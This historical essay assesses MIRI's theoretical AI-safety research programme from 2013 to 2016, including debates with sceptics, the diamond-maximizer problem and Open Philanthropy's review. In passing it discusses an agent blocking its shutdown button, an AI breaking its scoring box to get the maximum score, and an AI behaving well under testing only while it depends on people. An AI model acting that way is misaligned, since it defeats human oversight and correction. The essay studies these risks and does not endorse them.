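Yudkowsky wanted proofs because small risks add up. If every rewrite of the AI's code has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goal, the goal has a 63% chance of being corrupted after a million rewrites. Testing cannot easily rule out a risk that small. With proofs, if the axioms are true, a long chain is no riskier than a short one. Yudkowsky wanted proofs about the AI's own code, which runs in the predictable environment of a computer chip. He did not expect a real AI to prove things about the outside world, for which he considered formal logic a terrible fit.

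Readers questioned whether only proof could do this. One, addressed as Jonah, pointed out that the risk need not stay constant across rewrites. If the chance of failure is 1% at the first rewrite, 0.1% at the second, and keeps falling tenfold, the total never reaches 2%. A graduate student in machine learning, addressed as Jacob and almost certainly Jacob Steinhardt, suggested using the theory of martingales, which are random processes whose expected next value equals their present one. Another reader worked out a version. Let X be some measure of the AI's soundness between 0 and 1, where 0 is permanent catastrophe. If the AI makes only changes that do not lower the expected value of X, the chance that X never reaches 0 is at least the current value of X. An AI that starts at 0.99 would therefore have at most a 1% chance of ever failing, however many rewrites it makes.

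The same reader then admitted that this mostly restates the aim, because nobody knew what X was or how to keep its expected value from falling. The student thought the restatement was useful because it suggested other ways to work on the problem. Both approaches are mathematical, so the exchange gives little support to the view that MIRI should have been running experiments. It does show that a mathematician who took Yudkowsky's worry seriously did not have to start from logic.

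Jonah's larger objection was that MIRI's model of a self-improving AI was unlikely to be relevant. Someone could also model such an AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it values positions. Jonah guessed that there might be ten billion models about as plausible as MIRI's, so work on any one would almost certainly be wasted. He expected the first general AI to resemble the human mind, with many specialised parts and no mathematically defined goal. He thought it would be better to wait until people could see what such an AI looked like, and meanwhile to help thoughtful people into positions of influence.

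Yudkowsky answered that research ideas carry over from one computer program to the next, unlike guesses at a password. He would have welcomed a paper on how one economy could build another while keeping its basic prices fixed. He compared the tiling problem with chess, arguing that nobody could hope to build Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, without being able to say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power. Even someone who could say that would still be far from building it. He conceded that nobody could be certain the comparison held.

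Yudkowsky was right that arguing from the figure of ten billion would rule out nearly all early research. But the comparison with chess assumes that a real AI would be a limited version of an agent that acts on proofs, which Jonah doubted. Deep Blue was a limited version of the perfect player because it searched through possible moves in the same way, but not as far. MIRI only later took up the claim that its results would help whatever the AI's design.

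The student in machine learning was sceptical too. He doubted that an AI needed to prove its changes safe, or that it could, and he expected people to solve most of MIRI's problems as a side effect of more fundamental work. But he wasn't very sure of this, and he thought it reasonable for MIRI to continue its work, because a field makes progress when researchers with different intuitions follow different programmes.

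### The meeting of October 2013

On 27 October Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three sceptics: Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Steinhardt was studying computer science at Stanford, where Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. Karnofsky had called the meeting because the three sceptics kept telling one another that MIRI's strategy was bad, without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why. The following January MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript that it had edited and paraphrased, so the wording is only roughly what people said.

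Muehlhauser told them that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and other narrow techniques. MIRI studied logic because it believed that a safe AI would need a different design from the start, much as autopilot software does, and not because it expected the first general AI to be made of logic. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of giving results to a project about to finish an unsafe AI. He knew of no technique that would turn a powerful system made of arbitrary parts into a friendly one. He would accept a learned component, such as a vision system, in a Friendly AI as long as the part that rewrote the AI was rigorous.

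This reason has nothing to do with anyone's skills, and it counts against the idea that MIRI failed to notice machine learning. But it also lowers the chance that MIRI was searching in the right place. For the theory to help in the way Yudkowsky described, it had to be correct, and a careful project had to build an AI on it before someone else finished the kluge. Muehlhauser agreed that people often asked how a nonprofit could manage that, and called it quite a reasonable objection. Yudkowsky said he looked at the problem itself and tried to direct resources to it, rather than thinking in those terms.

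Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was so hard that people should wait for better tools. He argued that more advanced AI would help them with the philosophical problems and that they could experiment on it, whereas MIRI had only pure theory. According to MIRI's summary of the disagreements (2014), Yudkowsky replied that AI might develop too fast for people to wait, and that it was unclear whether anyone could build an AI that was both safe and very helpful with these problems.

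### Transparency

The group spent a long time on transparency, meaning how well people can see what an AI is thinking and why. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was also easier than expected. Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate.

Yudkowsky was pessimistic because researchers had always looked first for methods that worked and only afterwards tried to understand them. If understanding was hard, they gave up and used the method anyway. He had once tried to think of an ethical problem that contemporary AI might cause, for a chapter Nick Bostrom was writing, and came up with a bank whose neural network rejects applicants with typically black names although nobody has told it their race. He said something very similar had since happened. Steinhardt disagreed about the history. In his experience, people came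 to understand a method while getting it to work, because they had to debug it.

Then Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks were still around, "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt answered that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky tried to distinguish the old networks, which people had admired for being mysterious, from the newer deep belief networks, whose internal categories researchers could inspect. Steinhardt said the newer ones were rebranded neural networks. A deep network had won the image-recognition contest the year before, and Yudkowsky was misjudging the field in which his colleague expected general AI to arise.

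Amodei asked how much more attention to transparency the field would need to make a good outcome much more likely, such as two, ten or a hundred times as much. Yudkowsky did not give a number. He said that more effort would not produce a Friendly AI unless the nature of AI happened to make transparency easy.

People could investigate that by experiment on existing systems. Yudkowsky had said that his estimate of the whole problem's difficulty depended on it, Amodei agreed that it was central, and researchers were already making some attempts. If MIRI had been choosing problems by how much the answers would change its plans, transparency would have been a strong candidate. It is the clearest case in 2013 of an important question that MIRI's way of choosing problems left out. It would be unfair to blame only MIRI's mathematical tastes, though, because nobody in the transcript, not even the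 critics, proposes that MIRI should work on it.

### "Crisp and mathy"

Late in the conversation, it became clear that Steinhardt had misunderstood why MIRI was working on the Löbian obstacle. He had thought MIRI believed people had to overcome it before they could build a safe AI. Yudkowsky said the eventual theory of AI might take an approach in which the obstacle never arose. He valued it as a way to start on reflection, which is reasoning about one's own reasoning, and said, "It's crisp and mathy, and people can work on it." He considered such a problem extremely valuable because it was extremely difficult to separate out anything that others could work on.

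Steinhardt said he had heard Yudkowsky call it "not a big obstacle" several times, and had always taken him to mean a small obstacle. Yudkowsky was puzzled that he had so much trouble getting his meaning across. If Steinhardt, a computer science student who had argued with him in person, misunderstood, many mathematicians who read only the papers probably did too.

Yudkowsky also said that the obstacle itself would probably turn out to be irrelevant. He thought it would be sad, but still plausible, if all the work on it had taught people nothing about reflection. He thought it possible, but substantially less likely, that self-modification was the wrong way to approach AI. He would be astonished if an intelligence explosion, in which an AI rapidly improves itself, was the wrong thing to worry about.

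So MIRI chose its problem within the study of reflection for ease of work, but Yudkowsky had other reasons for studying reflection at all. The streetlight charge is true of the choice of obstacle, and MIRI's leaders had made it themselves. They called the obstacle a convenient place to start, so they can hardly have been rationalising. It is still an open question whether reflection and self-modification were the right area to study, and Steinhardt disagreed with MIRI about this. He did not accept that AI researchers generally saw reflection as an important problem, and he thought self-modification was only one of several useful ways of looking at AI.

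Steinhardt preferred another problem, which he had heard from Paul Christiano. The problem was how an AI with unlimited computing power could acquire someone's goals if it was supposed to pursue them but did not know what they were. Yudkowsky expected this kind of problem to be about 10% of the work, with the other 90% going into building an AI that would keep the right goals as it improved itself. He said he could state other unsolved problems of this sort, but none as crisp as the Löbian obstacle.

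He then proposed the problem of designing an agent that can rewrite itself but has no incentive to remove its shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested a program that checks an input every thousand steps or so and halts if it reads a one. Yudkowsky said this was a property of the machine, not of the mind running on it, and that the mind would build itself another machine. Steinhardt then suggested an agent that achieves as much as it can, subject to always halting on the signal. Yudkowsky replied that this agent would halt on the signal but would also put a hand in front of the button so nobody could send it. Steinhardt agreed, but said it was too early to work on the full problem because it depended on several others, including how an AI should represent itself as part of its environment.

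Here the usual roles were reversed. Yudkowsky was pushing a problem that was hard to state and close to what he feared, while Steinhardt wanted to start with something more manageable. Both thought researchers should find a tractable piece of a hard problem, but they disagreed about which piece because they had different ideas of what an AI would be like.

### Which people, and whose advantage

Muehlhauser gave the group several reasons for turning from strategy research to technical work at the beginning of 2013. One was academic attention, which MIRI had already cited in April. He said nobody else was going to do the technical work, and that it attracted cleverer people, whom he could then interest in strategy. He was starting a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book on superintelligence and had recruited some of the workshop participants. He also expected to learn things about strategy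 that only someone trying to design a Friendly AI would discover.

Steinhardt thought that "the most intelligent people" was too simple a target, because people have different relevant skills and he wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best ones for this problem. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with Steinhardt, the people he knew and others who worked on AI, and less with whichever academics happened to pay attention. He thought the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a team he trained himself, and that it needed a whole academic field, like string theory.

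Muehlhauser said this criticism confused him, because engaging academics was a large part of his job. He suspected that the disagreement was only about which academics to engage. Like the staff Karnofsky had interviewed in 2011, he worried that open research would help people build dangerous AI. Yudkowsky shared this worry and could not imagine how everyone would know how to build a Friendly AI without someone having learned how to build an unfriendly one five years earlier.

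They also disagreed about how much work MIRI had to do before it could hand a problem over. Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough, because academics are good at formalising problems. Yudkowsky believed he had to solve 50% to 80% of a problem first. Steinhardt agreed that this would attract more people, since MIRI would in effect be offering them an easy paper. But if Yudkowsky was right, MIRI could recruit outsiders only for problems it had already made mathematical, which were the ones that suited its own methods.

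When the others asked what made him better suited to the work than academics, Yudkowsky said, "I don't care whether I have rare or special skills." Karnofsky thought the question of skills was clearly relevant. Yudkowsky said he saw that people who invented theories of Friendly AI did not try to break them the way a security expert would, and he expected this to continue. Amodei called the argument circular because Yudkowsky's only evidence of an unusual ability came from a subject whose importance was in dispute. Karnofsky suspected that people were careless only because they didn't take the subject seriously, and that good academics would criticise their own ideas once they did.

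In April, MIRI claimed a comparative advantage in this research, and the evidence for that claim was Yudkowsky's work. Six months later, Yudkowsky said that his skills didn't matter. His reason for doing the work was that nobody else was doing it.

Muehlhauser did give some weight to comparative advantage. When he and Steinhardt talked again on 21 January 2014, Steinhardt suggested that MIRI present its work as part of a broader effort to make autonomous systems trustworthy. Muehlhauser liked the idea and said MIRI could then explain that it had chosen its own topics "in part due to comparative advantage" (MIRI 2014, a paraphrase of the conversation).

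In the same conversation, Muehlhauser said that program synthesis, in which software writes programs that meet a formal specification, might be even more likely to be useful than MIRI's decision theory, although he wasn't sure. Steinhardt agreed and said he didn't expect decision theory to be relevant. Program synthesis already received far more investment than Friendly AI research, so Muehlhauser could consistently think it more useful overall and still put MIRI's next dollar into decision theory. But he also said that Yudkowsky would probably not find such work useful, and that he himself thought a wider range of work might help than Yudkowsky did.

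Steinhardt's first choice was the problem of turning what people intuitively want from a system into a formal specification. He said few researchers worked on it because it was known to be very hard and nobody saw a good approach. He thought researchers would be especially interested if MIRI found a way to measure progress, since "People tend to work on what they can evaluate."

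## 2014 and 2015: the claim that foundations are needed whatever AI is built from

In 2013 a critic told MIRI that its model of a self-improving AI was one guess among billions. Over the next two years MIRI developed the reply that some gaps in the theory of intelligence would matter for almost any advanced AI, so researchers could work on them without guessing the design. If this claim of architecture independence is true, mathematicians who ignored neural networks in 2015 may still have been working on the right problems.

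Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, made the case in two documents. He and his colleague Benya Fallenstein wrote a technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Soares then defended the agenda's way of choosing problems in *MIRI's Approach* (Soares, 2015), an essay that MIRI (2015) published on 27 July as part of a fundraiser.

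### How MIRI chose its problems

The agenda names three challenges: building an AI that reliably pursues the goal it is given, specifying a good goal, and keeping the AI cooperative while its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the agenda is about reliability. Soares and Fallenstein justify this focus by how easy it was to start work, rather than by importance, saying that reliability raised the most questions people could already work on.

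They divided reliability into four topics. The first, realistic world-models, concerns how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent itself. The second, decision theory, concerns what would happen if a program did something that it will not in fact do. Suppose a program plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and recommends defecting, although the copy is certain to make the same move as the program. The third topic, logical uncertainty, is uncertainty about what follows from known facts, as when someone has the full blueprint of a complicated machine but still cannot work out which chute the ball will come out of. The last topic is how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself,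 where the Löbian obstacle arises.

Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that were tractable, uncrowded, focused on alignment, and unsafe to delegate to an AI. They thought program verification, which means proving that software meets its specification, was absolutely crucial, but they left it out mainly because an active community was already working on it. They were less sure that the problems they chose were focused on alignment. They admitted that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded to some people like general AI theory, and that a more intuitive list might have emphasized constraining an AI or teaching it values more.

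By 2015 Soares was finding problems by asking which parts of the challenge we still couldn't solve even if it were much easier than it is. He kept only the problems that passed three filters.

| Filter | What Soares meant by it | What it selects for |
|---|---|---|
| Tractable | People can do productive mathematical research on it today | Good light |
| Uncrowded | Ordinary work on more capable AI is unlikely to solve it | Neglectedness |
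| Critical | People cannot safely leave it to a machine | Work that humans must do first |

Soares's tractability filter is a streetlight condition. It is narrower than the agenda's, which required only concrete problems that allow immediate progress, because the progress must be *mathematical*. The filter excludes any problem whose next step is an experiment, however important the problem is.

The critical filter has more to do with safety. Nobody should ask an AI that might deceive its programmers to work out how to stop AIs from deceiving their programmers, but an AI with poor eyesight could still do good work on computer vision. The filter applies only to problems that somebody has to solve at some point, and it doesn't establish which problems those are.

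Soares called the filters "usually uncontroversial" and said the question itself was the controversial part. He claimed that asking it leads to problems whose solutions will help people design safer AI systems "regardless of their architecture". So the whole case for p, the chance that the answer lies where MIRI was searching, depends on the question.

But a challenge can be simplified in many ways, and each leaves different problems unsolved. Soares mostly assumed unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. In a footnote he mentions that others advocated assuming reliable predictions of human behaviour instead, and asking whether an aligned AI could be built from those. Someone could also have assumed a trained network with an excellent model of the world, and asked what was still missing. Assuming unlimited computing power removes most of the engineering and leaves questions of definition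 and proof, which suited a team of three that MIRI had selected for mathematics and computer science.

### Understanding before testing

Soares's first argument for theory was that testing will not be enough. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best ones, to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits lacked the capacitors that human designers would have included, and instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this danger unless the simulation included radio waves, which nobody would have thought to add. Soares expected much cleverer search processes to find much stranger solutions.

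Soares and Fallenstein wanted people to understand exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and exactly why that system should be expected to solve it. They accepted that the second has to wait until the system exists, but they thought people could start on the first at once.

The radio story is a good argument for understanding machines, but not for choosing abstract theory over taking a particular machine apart. Soares acknowledged that many researchers were building transparency tools for neural networks. Under his filters, their work was a reason for MIRI to do something else.

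### A computer the size of Jupiter

His main example was a problem that Yudkowsky (2015) had set out in *Diamond maximizer* that April. The problem is how to program a computer as large as Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, to make as much diamond as possible. The goal involves no human values, and it looks easy to define, since diamond is carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Soares said nobody knew how to write the program.

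People did know how to write one that maximises a score. The method comes from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter:

1. Take every program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the agent's actions lead to what it observes. Give shorter programs more weight.
2. Discard every program that disagrees with the observations so far.
3. For each possible plan, run the remaining programs and note the score that each one predicts.
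4. Carry out the plan with the highest weighted average:

value of a plan = sum over all hypotheses of (weight of hypothesis × score it predicts for the plan)

Suppose two hypotheses remain, with weights 0.75 and 0.25. The first predicts a score of 10 for plan A and 4 for plan B, and the second predicts 0 for A and 12 for B. Plan A's expected score is 7.5 and plan B's is 6, so the agent chooses A. Nobody needs to know how either hypothesis works inside, because each one includes the score in its output.

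Soares thought this method would solve computer vision, given an absurd amount of computing power. A box displays a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers, and the program learns to score well. The box has to be indestructible, because otherwise the program's best plan is probably to break it open and make it show the highest score forever.

To make diamond, the computer needs the same formula with "amount of diamond" in place of "score". But the hypotheses output predictions of what a camera will see, not an amount of diamond. One of them may contain a perfect model of every atom on Earth, but there is no general rule for finding the carbon in an arbitrary program. *Ontology identification*, an explanatory page on this problem, describes an extreme case in which a program predicts well because it simulates a universe where a superintelligent civilisation evolves and works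 out the predictions. To count the diamonds, someone would have to find that civilisation inside the program and read its thoughts.

Rewarding the computer for *pictures* of diamonds doesn't help, because it can hold pictures up to its own camera. A human supervisor could press a reward button whenever the computer does something useful, but the goal would then be a score again, and the computer may be much cleverer than the supervisor.

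*Ontology identification* also considers allowing only hypotheses written in terms of atoms. Each carbon atom is an object of type 6, and the computer counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. This works until the computer discovers nuclear physics. None of its hypotheses can describe a nucleus directly, so its best explanation of the evidence is that a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what its camera sees. It would then try to make diamond out of those indivisible atoms and ignore the carbon we know. A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Nobody had a formula for that decision, which is partly a matter of judgement, such as whether to count carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons.

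Soares concluded that an AI needs a multi-level model of the world that people can inspect and that keeps the goal attached to the right things as the model changes. A real AI would run into this problem of a changing model the first time it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, long before it discovered any new physics.

### What follows from not having a brute-force solution

Soares divided the open problems of AI into those that could be solved by brute force, given enough computing power, and those that could not be solved even then. He called deep learning "a very powerful and exciting tool" for making the first group practical to solve. He thought that group mattered more for making AI capable than for making it safe, and MIRI would work on the second group.

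*Unbounded analysis*, a longer defence of assuming unlimited computing power, gives the reasoning behind this choice. It argues that anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power cannot solve it with less. This is true, since a bigger computer can run any program that a smaller one can. For the same reason, if developers trained a network that makes diamond, it would also run on the Jupiter-sized computer, so they would have a solution in principle even if they understood very little of it. The lack of a brute-force solution in 2015 therefore showed that something was missing, but not that theory had to supply it.

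*Unbounded analysis* describes the method's risks. Nobody can run the code, so some mistakes are more likely to survive. A researcher may simplify away the part that was confusing, or use a Greek letter to stand for a quantity that nobody knows how to compute. One warning sign is that the paper is too easy to write. The page also says that computer scientists sometimes suspect that people who assume unlimited computing power can't or won't work with real code.

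For the claim that theory helps whatever the design, Soares's best analogy was probability theory. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence:

new probability = old probability × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ overall probability of the evidence)

If a program follows Bayes' rule, any hypothesis it gives zero probability stays at zero, whatever the evidence. A programmer who knows this can look through a system for such hypotheses and find out what it can never learn. The result holds in any programming language and on any hardware.

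A neural network, though, has no list of hypotheses with probabilities beside them. To use the theorem, the programmer first has to show that training the network approximates Bayes' rule, and over which hypotheses. The work of applying the theorem therefore depends on the architecture, even though the theorem itself doesn't. In 2015 nobody could say how much of that work MIRI's theories would need, because most of them didn't exist yet.

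Soares's claim was also narrower than "whatever AI is built from" suggests. He set aside brain emulations, and he expected any highly reliable AI to need at least some components built from the ground up for safety and transparency. This fits what MIRI's leaders had told their critics in 2013, that a safe AI would need a different design from the start. But it means the results would mainly help people willing to build such components. A company that trains one enormous network without them may get little from the results.

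### The argument from history

Soares conceded that people are bad at predicting technology decades ahead, but he thought they were reasonably good at laying its theoretical foundations that early, "when we put sufficient effort into it". That condition makes the claim hard to test, since anyone can say that a failed theory got too little effort. His evidence was a handful of cases, some of which support him much better than others.

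Soares began with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside. Poe was right, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In a 1950 paper, Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible moves. Soares counts 46 years from that paper to Deep Blue, which won a game against Garry Kasparov in 1996 and a match in 1997.

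Very little of Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) is about perfect play. Shannon estimated that a machine examining a million lines of play per second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. He called perfect play "quite impractical" and said the problem was to play a skilful game, perhaps as good as a strong human's. His program would look a few moves ahead, assume the opponent would choose the best replies, and judge the resulting positions with a rough formula. The formula counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, then subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. He took the piece values from chess players' experience and roughly estimated the smaller numbers himself. He also mentioned a plan to try a simple strategy on one of the computers then under construction.

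Shannon's practical program is a cut-down version of the perfect one, so the ideal did guide the design, as Soares said. But Shannon stated the ideal in a paragraph and moved straight on to real machines. His example is a good argument for writing down an ideal solution before building anything, but a much weaker one for spending years on the ideal alone. A defender can answer that Shannon found the ideal easy because Alan Turing and Alonzo Church had already done the hard part of working out what computation is.

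Turing and Church are the best example in MIRI's favor. They published their theories of computation in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and the theories have been useful ever since. But they were trying to settle a question in logic, not prepare for a technology. Their success shows that theory can come first, but not that people can identify in advance which theory a future technology will need. They also had a sign that they had found the right concept, because their definitions looked completely different but covered exactly the same functions. Soares and Fallenstein had no such sign in 2014. By their own account, nobody had a satisfactory theory of what would happen if a program acted differently, or a satisfactory way to assign initial probabilities to mathematical statements.

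Andrey Kolmogorov is a weaker example than Soares made him out to be. Kolmogorov put probability on firm foundations in 1933, after philosophers and mathematicians had reasoned themselves into paradoxes for centuries. But during those centuries people used probability successfully to price annuities and to handle errors in astronomical measurements. The foundations came after the applications, so Kolmogorov had many working examples to check them against. Soares and Fallenstein admit that practice has often come before theory, but they reply that theory must come first when mistakes could be disastrous. That may well be so, but needing the theory early doesn't show that anyone can produce it early.

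These cases are also all successes. People remember Turing and forget the theories that nobody used, so the list would look the same whether one such attempt in three succeeded or one in ten thousand. Soares doesn't count the failures, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

Defenders of theoretical work can reasonably reply that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that a few successful theories account for a large share of what science has achieved, so even a low success rate could justify funding a small group of theorists. This answers the claim that theory without experiments is never worth funding. But whether such a group is worth funding still depends on the success rate, which can't be estimated from the list, and theorists find it harder than experimenters to tell when they have failed.

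### The exchange with Jacob Cannell

Jacob Cannell, who expected advanced AI to resemble the brain, made the sharpest criticism of the essay in the comments under it. He told Soares that the worries in the essay reflected an old style of computer science that looks for exact solutions. Cannell wrote that modern machine learning is more like computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations and test which work best.

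Cannell suspected that unlimited computing power might even make the problem harder. Such an agent will naturally try to predict the far future in full detail, and its model of the world will become so complex that it is almost impossible to say which parts are valuable. Children start with a small model and simple values, and extend both together. Cannell proposed developing AI the same way, by testing a population of about a hundred childlike AIs, and keeping and improving the safest designs as they become more intelligent.

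Soares replied that he was not looking for exact solutions and would be astonished if the answer didn't involve a lot of statistics. He said of having too much computing power that "you can always just... not use it."

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, then put the objection in a better form. Extra computing power may not make the problem harder, but *assuming* it might direct researchers' attention "towards wrong parts of the search space". An agent like AIXI has enough computing power to use a single true model of the world, in which everything follows from the smallest parts. It has trouble identifying diamonds when the smallest parts turn out not to be atoms. A real system can't run such a model, so it has to keep several rough ones and switch between them, and it doesn't need to settle which one is true. The remaining problem is how to keep the concept of carbon in one model connected to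 the right things in another, and how to keep the AI's goal tied to that concept.

Sotala thought that anyone building a general AI would have to solve this problem, and that experiments in machine learning were the best way to do it. If so, the problem failed Soares's own filter, because ordinary AI research would deal with it. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the sceptics from the 2013 meeting, replied "+1".

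Soares argued to Cannell that messy methods often give way to good theory. In the 1970s, AI researchers building expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules, could have said that the world was too complicated for anything tidier. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another, and "suddenly a whole class of ad-hoc solutions were superseded." Soares believed that AI still lacked other tools of this kind.

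Cannell disputed this history, writing that graphical models quickly replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, while hand-built rules dominated robotics, vision and speech recognition for decades. He wrote that neural networks were finally displacing those rules in most fields, though not yet in robotics. He overstated the role of hand-built rules in speech recognition, which had relied on statistical models since the 1980s, but he was right that neural networks did more to replace such rules than Pearl's theory did.

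Cannell's argument about testing was weaker. Another commenter pointed out that an AI which depends on people has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of how it will behave once it no longer needs them. Cannell proposed raising AIs in simulated worlds where they would not know that they had makers. The commenter doubted that good behaviour there would carry over to the real world, where an intelligent AI would have many more options. Soares's point that testing isn't enough holds up better in this exchange than his choice of problems.

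Cannell also asked whether a theory for AI in general would cover artificial brains, and if not, which kinds of AI it would cover. This was the right question to ask about architecture independence, but Soares did not answer it, writing that he had no time to answer everything.

Soares asked Cannell to imagine meeting a programmer from the future who knew how to build a general AI, and asking how the AI forms a model of the world with many levels. Soares expected the programmer to explain the method and walk him through an example. He wasn't sure whether Cannell instead expected the programmer not to know either, and to say "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Cannell replied that his programmer would use various kinds of neural networks, but would have "pretty detailed knowledge of what the circuits are doing".

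### The diamond problem after deep learning

A programmer in 2026 would have to give roughly the answer that Soares wondered about, because the leading systems are big neural networks that developers trained for a long time. These systems can discuss diamond as a gemstone, as a lattice of carbon atoms and as an arrangement of nuclei and electrons, and can argue about whether carbon-14 should count. Nobody gave them a formula for moving between these levels. Programmers do not yet have the detailed knowledge of the circuits that Cannell's programmer has.

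Researchers can find some of what networks represent. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to match. So a system trained only to predict can end up with a model that people can inspect, which Soares said nobody knew how to build.

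A network can make excellent predictions without having found the physics behind them. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets, and it learned to predict them well. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the sample of data. This is a problem for anyone who needs the network's concepts to hold up in new situations.

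These results blur Soares's line between problems people can solve by brute force and problems they can't. Prediction is on the brute-force side, where he put deep learning. Yet training networks to predict has produced partly readable models of the world, which should fall on the other side. AIXI's hypotheses are opaque because AIXI accepts any program that fits the observations. A network of limited size, trained by many small adjustments, seems more likely to settle on concepts that people can recognise. This gives some support to Sotala's suspicion that assuming unlimited computing power had made the problem look different from the one real systems face.

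*Ontology identification* had suggested something similar: restricting the hypotheses to a language in which "diamond" would be a natural category that could be looked up, for example as category number 803,844. Networks do seem to form such categories, but researchers have to search for them afterwards without an index.

Having a concept of diamond is only half of the problem, because the AI also has to pursue diamond. Progress on this half is harder to find. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that their program Dreamer had taught itself to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, without human examples, by learning a model of the game and planning inside it. But Dreamer gets a reward for each step towards a diamond. In one task from MineRL, a set of Minecraft tasks for AI research, the agent similarly earns 1 point for a log, 2 for planks and 4 for a stick on its way to a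 diamond shovel. These rewards are scores, and the game is an indestructible box, so in Soares's terms Dreamer is an impressive solution to the easier problem.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued that ordinary training might be enough to make an AI pursue real diamonds, without anyone having to define "diamond". In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), he imagines a network that has already learned the concept of diamond from a large amount of data. Its trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other objects put in their place. Turner thinks the simplest change that fits these rewards is for the network to use its existing concept of diamond to guide its actions. Once the network can reason about its own training, he expects it to avoid changes that would lead to fewer diamonds.

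Turner presents this as a plausible story with many invented details. He claims only that the AI would make a lot of diamond, not as much as possible. He also lists Soares's worry as an open question, asking what happens to an AI's desire to be near diamonds if it takes itself for a robot and then discovers that it is running on a server farm.

Soares expected such training to produce a jumble of goals about glittering things, cut stones and being close to diamonds, and he doubted that the goal people wanted would come out on top when the AI reflected on them. Even if the method worked a little, he wrote, it would not teach people how to aim an idealised mind at a target. Turner replied under *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that telling someone to use deep learning for computer vision is good advice, even though it doesn't explain how the resulting network sees.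 He thought MIRI had chosen the wrong problem in maximising diamond, and that assuming unlimited computing power was "a subtle but serious trap" because it leads people to picture an AI that searches through every possible plan for the best one.

Neither of them can cite a test, because nobody has trained an AI that pursues diamond in the real world and followed it through a large change in how it understands matter, and nobody has written Soares's program for the Jupiter-sized computer. Meanwhile, developers have built much of the world-modelling half without the theory he thought they were missing. His warning that people would build powerful systems they don't understand has come true, but researchers who study the internals of trained networks are responding to it as directly as anyone working on foundations.

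## 2016 to early 2024: outside reviews, results and the end of the programme

In 2015 nobody could test whether MIRI's theories would help with a real AI, but experts could judge the mathematics and give an opinion on whether it mattered for safety. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and was then run by Karnofsky, asked twelve experts to do this while it was deciding how much money to give MIRI.

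### Open Philanthropy's review

MIRI put forward five of its best recent results. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and the fifth with how a proof system can reason about itself. Four advisers to Open Philanthropy (Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and Chris Olah) shared the papers with eight outside academics, all but one of them professors. MIRI had not yet written up the newest result, logical induction, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who worked for Open Philanthropy, reviewed it.

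Some of these people had already taken sides. Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt had disputed MIRI's strategy at the 2013 meeting, and Christiano had written papers with MIRI's researchers. But the outside academics mostly agreed with the advisers that the work was competent and not very impressive. In Open Philanthropy's rough summary, a bright graduate student with no supervisor might have produced as much in one to three years.

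The advisers mostly doubted that safety depended on solving MIRI's research problems. They strongly agreed that the work would probably be of little use if deep learning produced AI powerful enough to transform society within twenty years. This second judgement is now the most important in the review, because ten of those years have passed and the leading AI systems use deep learning.

The paper on self-reasoning proof systems drew very different judgements of its quality and its relevance. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews* (2016), an outside reviewer guesses that only about twenty people in the world had the mix of logic and programming skills needed to start such a project. One of the advisers thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than most safety research because they expected future AI to rely on rules of thumb rather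 than on proving theorems. In the terms of the streetlight example, MIRI had an unusually high q here, but the adviser thought p was low.

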